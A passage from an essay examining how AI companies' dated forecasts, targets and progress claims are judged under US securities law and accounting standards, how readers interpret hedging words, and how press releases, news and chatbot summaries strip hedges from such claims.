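The capability statements were claims about the present. Musk had called the technology "capable of zero intervention drives". The judges held that this didn't mean the cars had reached full autonomy, and Musk had noted that he still had to intervene. A few successful drives are enough to make "capable of" true, just as a few successes are enough to satisfy the "can" in OpenAI's definition of a research intern.

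The third group had eight statements about timing. The judges considered at least four of them clearly opinions and applied *Omnicare*. The investors had not alleged facts showing that Musk didn't honestly believe in his timeline. They pointed to letters Tesla had sent California's motor vehicle regulator about its technology, but these dated from late 2020 and March 2021, so they could not show that his earlier statements were false when he made them. Tesla had also confirmed to the regulator that Musk was "extrapolating on the rates of improvement". On that account, his dates were projections that depended on improvement continuing at those rates, although investors had heard him say he was "highly confident".

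The investors also failed to show scienter, which required alleging facts that made fraud at least as plausible as any innocent explanation. Musk's hands-on management didn't prove what he had learned. He had sold shares after the bad news came out, possibly to pay for Twitter. Tesla had also repeatedly warned that development might be slower than planned because the technology was complex and still evolving.

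The Ninth Circuit affirmed the dismissal on falsity and scienter, so its decision doesn't establish whether the safe harbour or puffery would have protected Musk's dates. The decision is marked as not precedent, and the panel later refused to rehear the case, according to Mealey's *9th Circuit Won’t Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology* (2026). Both courts ruled on the complaint alone, and neither found that Musk had believed his dates. The 1995 Act generally prevents investors from demanding internal documents until their complaint survives a motion to dismiss. The investors therefore never had the chance to ask for emails in which Tesla's engineers called a date impossible, which would have been the best evidence, if any exist.

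### Suits over the present tense

Tesla's customers have done somewhat better by suing over what the company said about its existing cars. In August 2025 a judge let part of a consumer case proceed as a class action. The main dispute was over the "Hardware Statement", Tesla's assurance that its cars already had the hardware they needed for full self-driving. Tushnet (2025), in *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case*, quotes the judge's reasoning that buyers who spend thousands of dollars on a self-driving package have very probably read Tesla's own description of it. Certifying a class doesn't settle whether the statement was false, but customers can check it against the cars' hardware without having to prove what Musk believed about the future.

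The best-known US enforcement cases of 2025 over exaggerated AI claims also concerned what products already did, rather than missed dates. In January the SEC found that Presto Automation, which sold an AI system for taking drive-through orders, had misled investors about how much the system depended on human help. In April prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with falsely telling investors that AI completed purchases. They alleged that contract workers were completing them by hand.

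This gives AI companies a reason to be more careful with progress claims than with forecasts. The table shows how a US court would probably treat some of their statements if a listed company had made them.

| Statement | Probable treatment |
|---|---|
| OpenAI set "internal goals" of an AI researcher by March 2028 | An objective, so forward-looking |
| OpenAI is "making strong progress" toward that goal | Close to "on track", and possibly also puffery |
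| OpenAI has "now reached the goal" of an intern | A claim about the present, with no safe harbour |
| Anthropic: "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | A forward-looking opinion |
| Anthropic attributed that expectation to Amodei's 2024 essay | A fact that anyone can check |

The last two rows come from the same web post. Under *Omnicare*, Anthropic's expectation would not be false if the company sincerely held it, even if the forecast turns out wrong. The attribution is easier to challenge because the essay didn't contain that date. An investor would still have to show that the misattribution mattered, which would be difficult because a company's own forecast probably matters more to investors than its source.

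Altman's warning that OpenAI might "totally fail" would also be weaker in court than it sounds. He is unusually frank about the uncertainty, but he doesn't name anything that could cause the failure. The possible bottlenecks in OpenAI's September 2026 post are closer to what the Act requires.

### Forecasts and projections in accounting

Accountants distinguish two kinds of financial prediction by their assumptions. In the standards of the AICPA, the American accountants' institute, a financial *forecast* shows the results a company expects, based on conditions it expects to exist and actions it expects to take. A financial *projection* shows what the company would expect given one or more hypothetical assumptions, which need not be likely. ISAE 3400, an international standard for accountants who examine such figures, makes almost the same distinction, calling the assumptions behind a forecast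 "best-estimate assumptions". For a company that sells subscriptions at $200 a year, the two might be:

A company makes a forecast when it says, "We expect to sell 1,100 subscriptions next year, for revenue of $220,000." It makes a projection when it says, "If we also opened an office abroad and sold 900 more there, revenue would be $400,000."

If the company never opens the office and earns $220,000, the forecast was right and the projection has not failed. The company can't describe the $400,000 as expected revenue unless it expects to open the office and sell 900 subscriptions there.

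An accountant would ask Anthropic to choose one of these labels for its June 2026 sentence about tasks that take a person weeks. If Anthropic expects the trend to continue, it should present the result as its expectation. Otherwise, it should label the trend as hypothetical.

The AICPA also restricts who should receive a projection. A forecast can go to anyone, but a projection on its own is meant for the company and for people negotiating directly with it, such as a bank considering a loan. Unlike a stranger reading it online, they can ask about the assumptions. Under ISAE 3400, an accountant must refuse or withdraw from an engagement if the assumptions are clearly unrealistic. These two rules would address much of Keyfitz's complaint about forecasters who avoid blame by calling their forecasts projections, but they apply to financial information, and no equivalent standard covers a company's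 statements about what its AI will be able to do.

### Anthropic's prospectus

By December 2026 one of the two companies had published a prospectus. On 1 June Anthropic announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft to the SEC. In the notice, which is a few sentences long and cites the securities rule for such notices, Anthropic says only that the filing "gives us the option to go public". The same month, Anthropic published its projection about AI capabilities in 2027.

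Anthropic made its prospectus public on 26 October and amended it on 2 November. Its shares began trading on 19 November, after an offering that valued the company at around $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). OpenAI also filed confidentially in June, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic’s IPO Reality Check*, but it doesn't plan to go public until next year, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*. Investors therefore have no public OpenAI prospectus to compare with the company's March 2028 goal.

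The safe harbour excludes IPOs, so it doesn't cover Anthropic's prospectus, though courts can still consider specific warnings under an older, judge-made doctrine. Investors who sue over a false statement in registration documents also don't need to prove that the company meant to deceive them. *Omnicare* was such a case, and it gives companies a strong reason to write "we believe" and "could".

The prospectus describes "Powerful AI" much as Amodei's essay does. The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril*, a Reuters analysis of the draft, quotes Anthropic as writing that such AI "can exceed top human experts across nearly all cognitive domains". It would control laboratory equipment and robots, and run for weeks with little or no human intervention. This definition is more demanding than the one Anthropic gave the US government in 2025, under which AI had to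 match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields. Reuters quotes no date for when such AI would arrive.

Anthropic did give dates for some of its financial obligations. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* quotes a passage about computing power rented from SpaceXAI. Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity has been delivered, "which we expect in December 2026". This forecast names an event, a month and a price, and both parties will know whether it came true. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts Anthropic's total purchase and lease commitments at about $895.4 billion, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. These are commitments in the strict sense, because Anthropic can't reclassify them as goals without its suppliers' consent.

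Anthropic also described its trends differently to the public and to investors. In June it had told the public that the curves in AI's abilities were unlikely to flatten. It told investors, "We do not expect our revenue will continue to grow at comparable rates", as quoted in International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The statements are compatible because one concerns AI's abilities and the other revenue, and the second was almost certain to be true. Second-quarter revenue was nearly 15 times what it had been a year earlier, and another year at that rate would have meant about $170 billion in a single quarter. Growth had already slowed by the third quarter, when revenue was 47% above the second quarter's, a pace that would multiply revenue by less than five in a year.

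Anthropic warned investors about the risks of self-improving AI, CBS News reports. It said that models could pass flaws on to their successors that would be "difficult to detect or remediate", and that new models might arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate them. Anthropic discussed such dangers in its June post too, but there it also described three possible futures and judged which was most likely. Companies usually list risk factors without estimating how likely they are.

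The document omits probabilities, which helps explain why informed readers disagreed about it. Reuters and CBS News emphasised its warnings of catastrophe, while Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot".

A long list of risks can also be legally sufficient and still give an outsider almost no help with a date. Nearly a third of the 335-page filing describes risks, but CBS News quotes Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, as saying that companies going public commonly list a great many. A company gains legal protection from each risk it adds and loses little by adding an improbable one. Tesla's warning that its technology was complex and still evolving was true every year from 2019 to 2023, but readers could not tell from it whether full autonomy was one year away or ten.

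The law's protection is also limited to investors. A student who chose a career because of a predicted date, or an official who planned around one, has no claim under Rule 10b-5 unless they bought or sold the company's securities. Even investors can't use the safe harbour provision to make a company revise an old forecast, because the provision creates no duty to update one.

Now that Anthropic is listed and reports to the SEC, its future forecasts can qualify for the safe harbour if it labels them and adds specific cautions. Its lawyers will probably insist on both. A post from 2027 may therefore contain many more hedges than the one from March 2025, even if nobody at the company has become less confident.

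## What experiments show about hedges, summaries and corrections

Readers learn from a hedge only if they attach roughly the same odds to it as the writer did, and only if press officers, reporters and chatbots leave it in. Researchers have tested both conditions, mostly with statements about health and climate change. None of the studies below tested how people understand AI companies' dated claims, so everything here about company dates is inferred from research on other topics.

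### Odds in words

In March 1951 the CIA office that wrote formal forecasts for the US government warned that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had worked on the forecast, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65%, but the official had assumed something much lower. Kent then asked the board members who had approved the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ran from about 20% to about 80%.

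Kent's remedy was a table that assigned odds to words. "Almost certain" would mean about 93%, give or take six points, and "probable" about 75%, give or take twelve. He reserved "may", "might" and "could" for events whose odds nobody could estimate. He hoped that "we expect", which was starting to appear in official writing, would come to mean the same as "probable". By his rules, Anthropic's "could emerge" of March 2025 gives no odds, while the "we expect" on its website means about 75%. Many of Kent's colleagues ignored the table or laughed at it, and some argued that language doesn't work that way.

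A survey soon showed which words people did agree on. Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, collected answers from 240 intelligence analysts and 63 officials at the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. They chose a percentage for each expression, in steps of ten. Wark counted a consensus if at least 70% of them came within ten points of the most common answer. These are the analysts' answers for some words that AI companies use:

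| Expression | Most common answer | Analysts within ten points of it |
|---|---|---|
| will | 100% | 91% |
| likely | 70% | 83% |
| good chance | 70% | 81% |
| may | 50% | 73% |
| expect | 80% | 64% |
| could | 50% | 60% |
| believe | 70% | 55% |

The figure for "expect" is relevant to Anthropic's early-2027 date. Greenblatt guessed that the company meant about 50%, but the most common reading among Wark's analysts was 80%. If Anthropic meant 80%, a miss would favour Greenblatt's view by nearly five to one. More than a third of the analysts were over ten points away from 80%, though, so nobody can hold Anthropic to that number. The 50% for "may" and "could" is also less informative than it looks, since people who have no idea of the odds may well choose 50%.

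Wark also asked what vague periods mean. Of the respondents, 19% took "the next few years" to mean two to three years, 30% two to four years, and 34% two to five years. In January 2026, Amodei wrote of a very strong chance that powerful AI would arrive within the next few years. Those three groups would have taken that to mean by January 2029, 2030 or 2031, respectively.

Wark's respondents wrote or read forecasts for a living. The largest test of the general public used the IPCC's scale, on which "likely" means a chance of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. For *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) questioned 25 samples of people in 24 countries and 17 languages. In every country, laypeople read the terms as closer to 50% than the climate scientists intended. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut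 by cloudy language*, an American news report on the study, 27% of readings matched the IPCC's meaning. That share rose to 40% when people also saw the numbers.

How well readers understand a phrase like "likely" seems to depend a great deal on where its numerical range appears. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, from the European Union's food safety agency, reports that giving people the IPCC's conversion table reduced the mismatch only slightly. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) compared several formats in an online experiment with 924 people, using the scale that American intelligence agencies follow. When the range followed the phrase in brackets, about two-thirds of readers' interpretations fell inside it, roughly twice the share among people who saw no numbers. Making readers click or hover to see the range helped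 much less. Defining "likely" in an appendix to a company report will therefore probably help few readers.

Experts have this problem too. In the 2025 study *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less, and one took it to mean 8 slopes in 100. An avalanche forecaster may call a 10% chance "likely" because 10% is alarmingly high for an avalanche. Someone who has worked for years on a technology that everyone thought was decades away could easily call a 20% chance of seeing it by 2028 "likely" for the same reason.

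The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that each person tends to use words like "likely" fairly consistently, but that different people mean quite different things by them. Other researchers doubt that even individuals are consistent. If the review is right, a reader who follows one executive for years can learn what that executive means by "likely", but can't assume that an executive at another company means the same thing.

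### Same odds, opposite advice

Hedges also point readers toward one outcome or the other. Teigen's *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (2022) describes an experiment about a patient considering a controversial migraine treatment. Nearly all participants who were told there was "some possibility" that it would help would have advised her to try it, compared with only a third of those who were told this was "quite uncertain". People took both phrases to mean a probability of about 30% to 35%. Of those who saw only a numerical probability, 58% recommended the treatment.

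Altman used both kinds of phrase about the same goals in October 2025. "We think it is plausible" and "we may totally fail" are compatible, but the first directs attention to success and the second to failure. A reporter who quotes only one of them shapes the reader's impression by that choice, even if the quotation is accurate.

People also choose between such phrases based on their earlier estimates. Teigen cites work showing that a speaker whose estimate has risen from 30% to 60% will typically call the event "probable", while one whose estimate has fallen from 90% to 60% will call it "not certain". A company that starts writing "not certain" about a goal it used to call "probable" may have lowered its estimate, or may have changed its wording for legal reasons.

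Readers can also become more confident when several forecasters use the same hedge. When two financial analysts both called a gain "rather likely", people inferred that it was "quite likely". That makes sense if the analysts worked independently. But AI executives read the same benchmark charts, and their staff move between the same companies, so four of them saying "likely by 2028" is much weaker evidence than four independent opinions.

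The studies of certainty bear most directly on headlines. Teigen and Juanchich (2024), in *Do claims about certainty make estimates less certain?*, ran nine studies with 2,784 participants, comparing statements marked as certain with plain ones. In the first, two men in a pub estimate the distance to two towns. One says that it is 50 miles and the other says he is certain it is 50 miles. Of the participants, 58% thought the man who didn't mention certainty was more confident. Across the studies, people often trusted the plain statement more and assumed it rested on better evidence, perhaps because people rarely declare certainty about things that are not in dispute.

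A headline writer who cuts "could" from "AI could do weeks of work in 2027" leaves a plain statement, which readers may find more convincing than "AI will certainly do weeks of work in 2027". By the same reasoning, Musk's "for sure" and "certain" may have led some listeners to doubt his dates. The point about Musk is a guess, because the experiment tested people judging distances in a pub, and Tesla's shareholders and customers may respond differently.

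### Dates and ranges

Researchers have studied the odds in forecasts far more than the dates. The closest experiments compare two ways of describing the same climate projection. A scientist can fix the year and give a range for the amount, such as a rise of 2.9 to 4.3 degrees Fahrenheit by 2065, or fix the amount and give a range of years, such as a rise of 3.6 degrees between 2054 and 2083. A 2015 experiment suggested that people found the second version more certain and more worrying. In *Does 'When' really feel more certain than 'If'?* (2019), Sleeth-Keppler, Lewandowsky and colleagues, two of whom had written the earlier paper, tried to repeat the result with 513 Americans. A second team tried it with projections about disease. Neither team found a difference.

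Only 36% of the 513 readers passed all three attention checks, but those who did showed no effect either. The evidence against an effect on concern was very strong, while the evidence against an effect on certainty was weak. An AI company faces the equivalent choice between "by the end of 2028 our systems will handle tasks of one to four weeks" and "between 2027 and 2030 our systems will handle tasks of two weeks". If readers react to both in the same way, the company may as well use the one that is easier to check, usually the version with a fixed date.

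A forecaster who gives a wide range is more likely to be right. But *Climate scientists' wide prediction intervals are more likely* (Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues, 2019) reports six experiments in which laypeople perceived wide ranges as less certain. A company that wants to sound competent therefore has a reason to write "late 2026 or early 2027" when it believes "some time between 2026 and 2032".

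According to Teigen, people also judge any outcome inside a range as correctly predicted, and outcomes just outside it as much less so, whatever level of confidence the forecaster attached. If powerful AI arrived in October 2027, many readers would count Anthropic's window as a miss, much as they would if it arrived in 2035. The confidence level often has little effect on the ranges people give, either. When researchers asked three groups of software developers for ranges they were 90%, 75% or 50% sure of, the groups gave equally wide ones.

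A phrase such as "as early as 2026" gives only one end of a range. Teigen argues that listeners fill in the rest by assuming the speaker is being as informative as possible. If a scientist predicts warming of "at least 1.5 degrees", people expect something like 1.7, because a scientist who expected 4 degrees would have named a higher minimum. By that logic, "as early as 2026" suggests 2026 or 2027, since a speaker who thought 2035 more likely would have named a later year. This may help explain why people so often repeated Amodei's earliest plausible year as his prediction. Teigen notes that researchers have rarely studied one-sided estimates, and his examples are amounts, so the idea needs testing with years.

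"Unlikely" causes the opposite problem. In one of the experiments in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, participants looked at model projections of sea-level rise and chose an amount that was "unlikely". Most chose values outside the models' range, above 1 metre or below 10 centimetres. Juanchich et al. also report that people in other tasks used "unlikely" for outcomes with no chance of occurring. On the IPCC's scale, "unlikely" allows up to a one-in-three chance. An official who makes no preparations after reading that human-level AI is "unlikely before 2028" may be ignoring a risk as high as one in three.

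The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that experts also give substantially different dates for the arrival of artificial general intelligence when a survey question is framed differently. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median date for human-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047 between 2022 and 2023. A reader can interpret such a change only if the question stayed the same.

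No study here tested how people read "by 2028", or whether they take "we aim to" as a prediction. An inexpensive experiment could find out. Each participant would read one version of a sentence such as "We aim to have an automated researcher by March 2028", with "aim to" either kept or replaced by "expect to", "could" or "will", and then estimate how likely the company thinks it is to succeed. If answers vary with a standard deviation of 25 points, about 100 people per version would give an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between two wordings. That is 400 people in total, fewer than in the climate replication.

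### From the paper to the newspaper

University press offices publicise research roughly as company blogs publicise a company's work, and researchers can compare their press releases with the papers behind them. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press*, examined 462 releases on health research that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011, and 668 news stories about the same studies. Of the releases, 40% gave readers more direct advice than the paper did. About a third stated cause and effect more strongly, and a similar share applied animal results to people.

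News stories mostly followed the press releases. When a release overstated cause and effect, 81% of the stories did too, compared with 18% when the release was accurate. Sumner and colleagues found little evidence that exaggeration brought a study more coverage. Their study was observational, so they couldn't rule out that some findings lead both press officers and reporters to exaggerate. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the comparison on research from 2014 and 2015 in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*.

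*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial of 312 releases from nine press offices. Some releases had their headline and main claim matched to the strength of the evidence, some had an explicit warning about cause and effect added, and some had both changes. The news covered 55% of releases, whether or not they were assigned more accurate claims. The assignment had little effect on what reporters wrote, partly because the other releases also became more careful during the trial.

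Results were better among releases that actually contained the cautious wording, though these comparisons are no longer randomised. About 60% of news headlines matched the evidence when the release's headline did, against 32% otherwise. The explicit warning reached only 20% of the stories. Caution therefore seems much more likely to reach the news as part of the main claim than in a separate sentence, which a busy reporter can skip. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (2016) attributes such omissions to newsrooms having fewer staff and more stories to file, which leads reporters to routinely reuse release text without enough checking.

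This probably applies fairly well to AI companies. Anthropic's March 2025 submission corresponds to the paper and its web post to the press release, and the overstatement was already in the web post before any reporter covered it. However, a health reporter can usually look up the paper, while for most company claims the blog post is the only source. Press offices can also improve after someone measures their overstatements. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) reports a fall in overstated claims after the 2014 study, although a before-and-after comparison can't show that the study caused it.

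### When a machine does the summarising

Many people now learn about company announcements from chatbot summaries. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. A typical error was turning "the drug helped the patients in this trial" into "the drug helps patients". DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 overgeneralized in this way in 26% to 73% of cases, even when prompted for accuracy. The odds of an overbroad claim were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those by human experts.

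The 26% to 73% range comes from three models of early 2025. Newer models in the study tended to do worse than their predecessors, but that trend may not have continued over another year and a half of releases.

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested later models on hedges. The models rewrote 397 scientific findings, either paraphrasing them or rewriting them as if for *The New York Times*. They also rewrote 800 sentences from radiology reports, either paraphrasing them or simplifying them for patients. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, then judged which version sounded more certain. It saw each pair twice, in both orders, without knowing which text was the original.

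In the newspaper task the small models changed the expressed certainty in 44% to 75% of the sentences. Most models raised certainty more often than they lowered it, typically by a ratio of 1.5 or 2 to 1. Sentences that began with a lot of doubt fared worst. Four of the five models made 50% to 75% of the uncertain scientific findings sound more certain. For the largest models that Belem and colleagues tried on the newspaper task, the direction of the error depended on the company:

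| Model | Certainty changed | Raised | Lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 15% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 32% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 70% | 50% | 20% |

GPT-5.4 made claims sound weaker twice as often as it made them sound stronger, so even among models from the first half of 2026, not every chatbot mainly drops hedges. Belem and colleagues didn't test the flagship models that OpenAI and Anthropic have released since. Larger Claude models did better, with the rate falling from 75% for the smallest to 56% for the largest, but larger GPT models did not.

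The percentages are also less certain than they look. When 129 people judged a sample of the pairs, they agreed only weakly (0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The judging model tracked the average human view better than a typical person did, which is a good reason to use it, but many of the "changes" are ones that some readers wouldn't notice. The best comparison is with news sentences that people wrote about the same findings, where the same judging model found a change in 24%. This comparison is rough because those writers had other goals and more context, but every model in the newspaper task scored well above 24%.

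Summarizing a summary could distort its certainty further. Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output five times. For scientific findings, nearly all the distortion came in the first round. For radiology sentences, the small Claude model had raised the certainty of 20% after one round and 40% after five. If each round had independently inflated a fifth of the remaining sentences, 67% would have been inflated after five rounds, so some sentences seem to be much more vulnerable than others. A company's hedged projection, with an "if" and two "coulds", is more like the radiology reports, which contained about three times as many hedging words as the scientific findings.

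Asking the model to be careful helps somewhat. Adding instructions to keep the meaning, invent nothing and preserve the level of certainty cut the rate in the newspaper task from 64% to 42%. The last instruction roughly balanced the errors in the two directions, so a reader of many summaries would no longer be misled on average, though any one summary could still be wrong. In the whole-abstract task, which is the closest to summarising a company post, the small models changed 15% to 25% of the claims and raised certainty 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. Belem and colleagues haven't validated that version of the test against human judges to the same standard.

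Drafting with chatbots may remove hedges from the original text. In *SciZoom* (2026), a collection of machine-learning papers from before and after chatbots became common, hedging words fell by 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per thousand words of abstract, while assertive words such as "demonstrate" stayed level. The drop is consistent with machine editing, but changing fashions in a fast-growing field could also explain it. The altered summary of Anthropic's June post also lost a hedge, replacing "could" with "expected", though nothing shows whether a person or a machine wrote it.

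### What a correction can repair

An accurate article does not reliably correct the impression left by a misleading headline. Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2014), in *The effects of subtle misinformation in news headlines*, gave people articles whose headlines stressed a minor point over the main one. The headlines affected what readers remembered and inferred, even though the articles contained the correct information. An accurate quotation late in an article therefore does not cancel the effect of a headline that presents a goal as a forecast.

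People can keep relying on a claim after it has been corrected, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. *Sources of the continued influence effect* (Johnson and Seifert, 1994) describes the classic experiment, in which people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. When asked why there had been so much smoke, many people still blamed the paint and gas, even though they remembered the correction. The effect shrank when the correction offered another cause, such as evidence of arson.

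*A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that corrections removed most but not quite all of a false claim's influence. Corrections worked better when they told a coherent story and when they came from the source of the original error. They worked less well when the false claim had come from a trusted source, had been repeated many times, or was corrected after a delay.

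A correction can work better just after a claim than before or alongside it. Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021), in *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, showed 2,683 people true and false headlines with a label before, during or after each one. A week later, those who had seen the label afterwards made 25% fewer mistakes than people who had seen no labels, compared with 9% fewer for a label shown alongside the headline and 6% fewer for one shown before it. These labels followed the headlines within seconds, so the result doesn't contradict the finding that long delays weaken a correction.

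The AI Futures Project's correction in January 2026 had some of these advantages. It came within weeks, gave the right dates and explained the error, but it came from the forecasters, not the newspapers. Anthropic's attribution of an early-2027 date to Amodei's essay is in a worse position by these standards. It has gone uncorrected since March 2025, other people have repeated it, and readers have good reason to trust Anthropic about its own chief executive.

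In the fire experiments, the false claim is about the world, and a later message can flatly deny it. When a reporter turns "our goal is March 2028" into "OpenAI expects March 2028", the error is about what the company said, and both sentences leave a reader thinking of the same system and the same month. A reader who accepts the correction may keep the date and forget the reason for doubting it. These experiments don't show how often that happens, but a study could measure it by asking people a week later what odds the company gave, as well as what date.

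## How to read and correct a dated claim

Many of the errors in the earlier cases happened because somebody shortened a sentence before working out what it claimed. A reader or reporter can avoid this by leaving the paraphrase until last:

1. Find the original text. If a company published both a paper and a blog post about the same work, read both.
2. Copy the verb and every hedge word for word, including an "if" in the sentence before.
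3. Decide whether the claim is a forecast, target, commitment, conditional projection, planning assumption or progress claim.
4. Fill in the seven parts (event, date, probability, conditions, speaker, audience and judge) and mark the ones the speaker left blank.
5. Look for earlier and later versions.
6. Write resolution criteria.
7. Paraphrase the claim.

The fourth step matters because people fill in missing details without noticing. TechRadar did this when it wrote that OpenAI's automated researcher would be publicly available, which Altman had never said. A reporter who has written "release: blank" will either ask the company about a release or leave the point out.

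For the sixth step, it helps to follow Metaculus's advice to replace a question that fails the clairvoyance test with several specific ones. "Will the US decline as a world power?" could become separate questions about the country's GDP ranking, the dollar's reserve status and public debt. "A true automated AI researcher" could similarly become separate questions about whether the system proposes projects, finishes them and notices its own mistakes.

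Two rules in the Metaculus *Question Approval Checklist* suit company claims particularly well. The headline should be neither stronger nor weaker than the criteria under it. The outcome also shouldn't depend on somebody saying particular words, because a public figure under pressure will often choose vague ones. One of the checklist's bad examples is a question about when the losing candidate in the 2020 US election would concede. "OpenAI announces that it has an automated AI researcher" has a similar flaw, although OpenAI is under pressure to say the words rather than avoid them.

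### OpenAI's forecast of discoveries

On 6 November 2025 OpenAI wrote, "In 2026, we expect AI to be capable of making very small discoveries." For "2028 and beyond" it was "pretty confident we will have systems that can make more significant discoveries", adding in brackets, "though we could of course be wrong". Both are company forecasts, and their audience includes policymakers, since the same post recommends how to regulate AI. OpenAI gave no probability, did not say who would judge whether the forecasts came true, and did not define "very small" or "more significant".

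Altman made an earlier version of the claim in an October 2025 post on X, where he wrote that OpenAI expected that its systems "may be able to make small new discoveries" in 2026 and that in 2028 "we could be looking at big ones". The November post sounded more confident but predicted smaller achievements. It also referred to "AI" rather than OpenAI's own systems, so a discovery by another company's model would count too.

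Four news reports changed the November wording in different ways: DT Next's *AI to make more ‘significant discoveries’ by 2028 and beyond, says OpenAI*, The Decoder's *OpenAI says your routine work is too mundane for you to notice*, Business Today's *‘We’ve crossed a major threshold’* (2025) and a story on the Indian news site Mathrubhumi.

| Report | Discoveries in 2026 | Discoveries from 2028 |
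|---|---|---|
| DT Next | AI "can make" very small ones | OpenAI is "confident" |
| The Decoder | "modest" ones "by 2026" | "more significant breakthroughs expected by 2028" |
| Business Today | "small" ones "by 2026" | "major breakthroughs" by 2028 |
| Mathrubhumi | AI "may make only minor discoveries" | AI "will be capable of making significant discoveries" by 2028 |

Mathrubhumi misreported two claims in one article, weakening the 2026 claim and strengthening the later one. The small change from "in 2028 and beyond" to "by 2028" gives OpenAI at least a year less on the stricter reading of "by".

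To score the 2026 sentence, a reader has to define a discovery. An episode from October 2025 shows what the definition must exclude. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI manager Weil*, senior OpenAI staff, including its head of science, Kevin Weil, boasted that GPT-5 had solved several open mathematical problems. Mathematicians pointed out that it had found existing solutions in old papers, and the staff deleted their posts. Here is a test that would have rejected that claim:

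> By 31 December 2026, an AI system will have produced at least one scientific or mathematical result that is not in the earlier literature, without a person supplying the main idea. At least two specialists who don't work for the company that built the system will have publicly accepted the result as correct and new.

Anyone who writes criteria after the event can choose them to get the answer they want, so it helps that this forecast passes easily. The Decoder reported that in January 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said GPT-5.2 Pro had solved a problem posed by Paul Erdős "more or less autonomously". Tao cautioned that many of the Erdős problems had never been studied systematically.

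A stronger case came by June, when an unreleased OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old geometry conjecture by Erdős. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* quotes two outside mathematicians who accepted the disproof. Timothy Gowers wrote that no earlier AI-generated proof had "come close" to its standard, and Daniel Litt called it the only interesting result AI had so far produced autonomously. OpenAI had asked both for their views, which is a reason to look for other judges, but the later results, taken together, don't raise the same doubt.

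The essay also objects that a mathematician reproduced the disproof with the publicly available ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. This weakens the case that the unreleased model was a big step forward, but not OpenAI's forecast, which was only about whether AI could make such a discovery.

### Was the forecast too cautious?

By autumn, "very small" no longer described what AI was doing in mathematics. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a solution to a question about fluid motion that had been open for roughly 90 years, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. In October, the company released hundreds more results in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Later that month, it announced that a model had proved part of another prize problem, on the Yang–Mills equations of particle physics, and on 10 November five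 outside physicists said they were satisfied. Anthropic's Claude then helped to prove the Riemann Hypothesis.

These progress claims need the same careful reading as the forecast. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents attempted about 4,000 problems and solved at least 372, or roughly 9%. Only 127 of the solutions, about 3% of the problems attempted, came with code that a computer can check. OpenAI didn't publish a list of the failures. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts, all from the group without such code.

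Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians used several programs to confirm every step of the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. A program can confirm that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, but a person still has to check that this statement is the Riemann Hypothesis. On 25 November, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* (2026) reported that nobody outside the team was known to have checked this, but that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard was 98% or 99% certain that the proof was correct.

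A sceptic could also argue that a discovery has to add understanding. Levent Alpöge, who worked with Claude on the Riemann proof, admits he doesn't yet fully understand the proof. By that stricter definition, the huge machine-written proofs might not count until people understand them, but the geometry result would, because mathematicians understood it well enough to rewrite its proof clearly.

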